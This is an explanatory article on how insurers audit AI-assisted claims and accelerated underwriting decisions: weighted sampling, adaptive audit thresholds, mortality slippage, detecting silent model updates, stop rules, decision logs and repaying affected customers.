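A simple random sample contains mostly ordinary claims. Of the 20,000 claims, suppose 500 are for more than 1,000 dollars and 1,500 are smaller claims with handwritten invoices. A random sample of 600 would include about 15 large claims, and if 2% of large claims were decided wrongly, there would be a 74% chance that the sample included none of those errors. The insurer can instead sample each group separately and check a larger share of the rare claims.

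| Group | Passed | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in group | Average error | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, printed | 18,000 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 180 | $40 | $7,200 |
| Small, handwritten | 1,500 | 150 | 9 (6%) | 90 | $40 | $3,600 |
| Large | 500 | 150 | 3 (2%) | 10 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| All | 20,000 | 600 | 15 | 280 | $110 | $30,800 |

Dividing 15 errors by 600 claims gives 2.5%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents handwritten and large claims. Each printed claim in the sample stands for 60 claims, each handwritten one for 10, and each large one for about three. With those weights, the error rate is 280 in 20,000, or 1.4%. Large claims account for 4% of the errors but 65% of the money.

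Weighting can change an audit's result a great deal. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), people checked 350 LinkedIn records that an AI model had labelled and found 62 misses and eight false positives, a ratio of about eight to one. The paper estimates the ratio at 22 to one, presumably because the sample overrepresented records the model had flagged. Its method uses a pilot like this to decide where to sample next, and the recommendation here was to draw the second sample from the unflagged records. A life insurer could likewise sample extra files in which the software found no serious illness.

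Life insurers also measure errors in money. In *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, Hu and Kocisak (2026) give the example of a 35-year-old man who is charged too little for a $250,000 policy, which adds $69 in today's money to the expected cost of claims. They recommend a percentage measure when faster underwriting is meant to increase sales, and a dollar measure when it is meant to save costs. Automatic claims handling is mainly meant to save costs, so the dollar column in the table matters more.

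### Spot checks that move the threshold

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, make auditing continuous. An expert checks every case below a confidence threshold and a random share of those above it, and each error found moves the threshold. Their method limits the share of the software's errors that go unaudited, which differs from the error rate among unaudited claims. If the software gets 200 claims wrong and 20 of them go unaudited, that share is 10%. If 8,000 claims went unaudited in total, the error rate among them is 0.25%.

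In the simplest version, the threshold changes after each error found by

η × (1 − π − α) / π

where π is the chance the case had of being checked, α is the target share and η sets the size of the steps. Suppose the target is 10%, the insurer spot-checks 5% of the claims above the threshold, and η is 0.001. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.017, because it stands for 20 errors. An error found below the threshold lowers it by only 0.0001.

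The method doesn't require next month's documents to resemble last month's, which is an advantage over a single test. But its guarantee is weak when errors are rare, as Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge. With these settings, the software would have to make 10,200 errors before the guarantee came within ten percentage points of the target. The method also assumes that auditors are always right. For most insurers, the guarantee is less useful than the rule of always checking a random sample of claims above the threshold.

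### How life insurers audit accelerated underwriting

Life insurers have done something similar for more than a decade. In accelerated underwriting, applicants who look healthy from their answers, prescriptions and other records skip the usual blood tests and medical exam. Few of these customers have died so far, so death claims don't yet show whether the insurer judged them correctly.

Insurers use two kinds of random audit. In a random holdout, the insurer picks an applicant who qualified to skip medical tests and puts them through full underwriting before making an offer. In a post-issue audit, it issues the policy and then orders the customer's medical records.

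In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covered 30 American insurers, 59% used random holdouts. Among those that could estimate the rates, holdouts averaged 9% of applications. *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li, 2023) found that holdouts fell from an average of 8% of eligible applications in 2019 to an expected 4% in 2022, though one company's large cut explains most of the drop. Post-issue audits stayed at around 5%. Munich Re's Canadian arm says in *Random holdouts* that the number of cases matters more than the percentage, and recommends several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year.

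The largest published set of results comes from the same reinsurer's American business. Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, analysed audits of more than 33,000 people in 30 programmes. The audit and the accelerated decision gave the same risk class in 81% of cases. Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* breaks the results down by type of audit.

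| | Random holdouts | Post-issue audits |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk class | 77% | 86% |
| Estimated extra mortality | 12% | 15% |
| What each finds more often | Smoking, high cholesterol, small differences in class | Undisclosed illness, substance use, high blood pressure |

The extra mortality, which insurers call mortality slippage, is the increase in expected death claims from putting people in the wrong risk class. Insurers estimate it from the audits rather than by counting deaths. Hu, Pickett and Waas (2025), in *Assessing Mortality Impact of Digital Underwriting Evidence*, explain that insurers assign a relative risk to each class, then compare the total risk under both decisions. Suppose accelerated underwriting puts 100 people in a class with a risk of 1. Full underwriting leaves 90 there, moves eight to a class with a risk of 1.5 and moves two to a class with a risk of 4. The total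 rises from 100 to 110, so slippage is 10%, and the two people in the highest-risk class account for more than half of the increase.

Post-issue audits can match the original decision more often than holdouts do and still show higher slippage, because the mistakes they find are more serious. Holdouts also find nine times as many applicants whom the accelerated process had judged too harshly, which lowers the holdout estimate of slippage.

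Companies' estimates of slippage vary widely. Klein and Li report an average of 17% from 15 companies' holdouts in 2022, ranging from −4% to 70%. In Gen Re's survey, about two-thirds of insurers estimated their slippage at between 6% and 15%.

#### What carries over to extraction

Most of the reasons Munich Re lists for the class changing in 19% of cases, such as weight, smoking and cholesterol, concern facts that the accelerated process didn't have or that the applicant got wrong, so the 19% is not an extraction error rate. People also still make most of these decisions. In Munich Re's 2024 survey, *Accelerated underwriting trends*, the average share of cases accelerated without a human underwriter was 11%.

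Munich Re advises insurers to choose holdouts after all the underwriting rules have run, and only from cases the system would have accepted. An insurer auditing automated claims decisions should likewise sample claims that passed every check, because the others have already gone to a person.

The mistakes an audit can find depend on the evidence it uses. Rereading a file won't expose an altered invoice, so an insurer could reread several hundred files and also check a few dozen of them with the clinics that issued the invoices.

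Extraction audits have a big advantage over holdouts because nobody can withdraw from a second reading of an invoice that the insurer already has. When an insurer selects applicants for a holdout, about 10% withdraw, according to a survey that Seeman and Herzog cite, and people with something to hide are more likely to do so. Munich Re's *The New Paradigm for Risk Selection* warns that a high withdrawal rate can skew the results. If the insurer has already paid, an extraction audit also doesn't make the customer wait. But the insurer should check sampled refusals before it sends the letter, as in a holdout, so that the people in the sample don't suffer from the errors it finds.

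Seeman and Herzog recommend starting with a high audit rate, even 100% in a pilot, and reducing it as results come in. In a survey by the Society of Actuaries (2022), some American regulators expected insurers to add a financial margin for extra deaths until a new programme had enough experience of its own.

### When documents, models or customers change

An audit's result applies to the period it covers, and drift can make it out of date within a day. For example, a hospital chain might move the total to the second page of its invoices, causing the software to return the subtotal from the first page instead.

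Vendors' updates are harder to see. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial model services from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers sent each model the same short prompt and recorded the probabilities for the first token of its response. They had no list of real updates to compare with, so they counted only very large jumps in these probabilities. They concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model a company describes in its compliance documents may therefore not be the one it is using.

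An undisclosed model update can damage the model's output. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 without a version change. Formatting changes alone can cause such a drop, but formatting matters in extraction too, especially for dates. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes another change in GPT-4 that spring, which developers took about a week to notice. Alarms that count failed requests don't catch these changes, because the model still returns an answer.

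The hourly test for such changes costs about 14 cents a year per model by the researchers' estimate, but it needs token probabilities, which some vendors don't provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the model's output. It searches for prompts to which the model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another, because even a small change in the model will shift how often it gives each one. Neither test shows whether the new model reads invoices better or worse.

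The insurer can cause drift itself by changing the prompt. An instruction to "always return a diagnosis code" may leave fewer fields blank by making the model invent codes. A new prompt therefore needs the same tests as a new model.

Customers may also learn what gets approved without review. Seeman and Herzog found that 40% of the smokers in their audits hadn't disclosed that they smoked. This share had risen over time, which they suggest is because more people now know about policies without medical tests. But within individual programmes the share fell about as often as it rose, so part of the trend probably comes from new companies joining the data. Audits can discourage lying if applicants know that some of them will have to take a test. An insurer could likewise tell clinics that it checks a random share of small invoices, without saying which.

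These figures can warn an insurer before the next audit does:

| What changes | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| The automation rate or the average score jumps | The vendor changed the model, or customers are sending different documents |
| More fields come back empty, or suspiciously few do | A new layout, or a changed prompt |
| Reviewers correct one field or one clinic's invoices more often | The software is misreading a template, possibly above the threshold too |
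| More claims arrive just below the cap on automatic payments | Claimants or clinics have learned where the cap is |
| Average payments change for one type of treatment | A repeated misreading, or a real change in prices |

### When to retest, slow down or stop

An insurer should retest before every change it makes, after any warning like those in the table, and at fixed intervals even if nothing seems to have changed. *RADE* (2026) recommends running each new version on a fixed set of old cases, to see what the update changed, and on a fresh set, to see how the system performs on current documents.

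*RADE* also proposes measuring change as the share of cases in which the old and new versions produce different outcomes. If 60 of 2,000 stored claims switch between payment, refusal and review, the share is 3%. The update may have improved those decisions, so people have to read the 60 claims. The measure would not count a claim that both versions pay but for different amounts, so the insurer should compare the amounts too.

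*Test Before You Deploy* proposes blocking an update until it passes such tests. That works if the insurer decides when to switch versions. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the insurer can only run the tests afterwards and stop automatic decisions in the meantime.

An insurer should set the rules for stopping automated decisions before it sees the audit results, because stopping will create a backlog that gives managers a reason to explain bad results away. Here is a possible set of rules for an insurer that has a 1% error limit and audits 300 random claims a month.

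| Audit result | Response |
|---|---|
| At most six errors in the last 1,200 claims | Keep the threshold |
| More than six in the last 1,200 | Raise the threshold, or send the worst group to reviewers |
| Seven or more in one month's 300 | Stop automatic decisions until someone finds the cause |

In a sample of 1,200 claims, the upper confidence limit stays below 1% only if there are six errors or fewer. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, about 3% of months would have seven or more errors, so the insurer would stop without a new cause about one year in three. If the rate jumped to 5%, the insurer would almost certainly stop in the first full month, but a rise to 2% would trigger a stop in only about 39% of months. The middle rule is also strict. An insurer with a true rate of 0.5% would exceed six errors in about 39% of four-month periods, so it needs either a larger sample or a rate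 well below its limit.

Even a successful monthly audit is slow. At about 6,700 automatic decisions a month, a 5% error rate produces more than 300 wrong decisions before the results are in. Running the stored test claims every day would catch many model changes sooner.

The insurer should respond to some events without waiting for statistical evidence. If it detects a model change it didn't approve, it should send claims to human reviewers until the tests are done. If auditors find the same misreading on two invoices from one clinic, the insurer can stop automatic decisions only for that clinic. It also has to practise stopping the system. According to Monitaur's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026), a blog post by a software vendor, regulators want companies with autonomous AI agents to show that they can stop the system and return to a safe version.

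### What the log must hold

To reconstruct a decision, someone has to be able to see what the software saw. Running the document through the software again isn't enough, because the model may have changed. For each case, the insurer should keep:

- the files exactly as the customer sent them
- the OCR text, the model's full output, the extracted values and their positions on the page
- the confidence scores, before and after any recalibration, and the results of the other checks
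- the versions of the model, prompt and OCR engine
- the threshold, caps and policy rules in force that day, and the customer data the software looked up
- the decision, the letter to the customer and anything a person changed
- the case's chance of entering the audit sample, and the auditor's result if it did

The Society of Actuaries (2019) similarly recommended that insurers using accelerated underwriting store all the evidence behind each decision, including third-party data. Insurers can easily forget to record each decision's chance of being selected for audit, but without it they can't weight the audit results correctly.

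The exact version of the model isn't always available. For *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used four models in September 2026 through an online gateway that offered no dated versions, so they recorded the model names and dates of use instead. An insurer in that position can also store the daily results on its test claims, which show when the model's behaviour changed.

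### Repaying customers

Suppose an auditor finds that the insurer underpaid a customer because the software took the subtotal from the first page of a hospital chain's new invoice. The insurer searches the log for every claim with the same invoice template and finds 2,400. People reread them all and find that the insurer underpaid 900 customers by an average of 35 dollars, or 31,500 dollars in total.

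A sample could have estimated that total but not identified the 900 people. *Governance by Evidence* multiplied some of the AI's counts by about 0.42 based on its audit, which corrects a total without showing which records are wrong. An insurer can use the same kind of estimate to decide how much money to set aside, but it still has to identify the affected customers.

The insurer should pay customers it owes money without waiting for complaints, explain the mistake and add interest where the delay was long. It should reopen wrong refusals even if the appeal deadline has passed, since the customers could not have known that the software had misread their documents. If it charged an applicant too much because of his father's heart disease, it should refund the extra premiums and charge the right price from then on. It should usually not try to recover small overpayments, because the customers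 did nothing wrong and the insurer chose to pay without reviewing the claims.

When a post-issue audit shows that a life insurer should have declined an applicant, the insurer may rescind the policy, cancelling it as though it had never existed. Of the 15 companies in Klein and Li's survey that run such audits, five said they always rescind in these cases and ten said they sometimes do. Rescinding can be fair if the applicant hid an illness. But if the 52-year-old's doctor sent all 90 pages and the software missed the line about heart disease, the insurer had the information when it made the offer. The applicant might have trouble proving that if the log doesn't include the original file.
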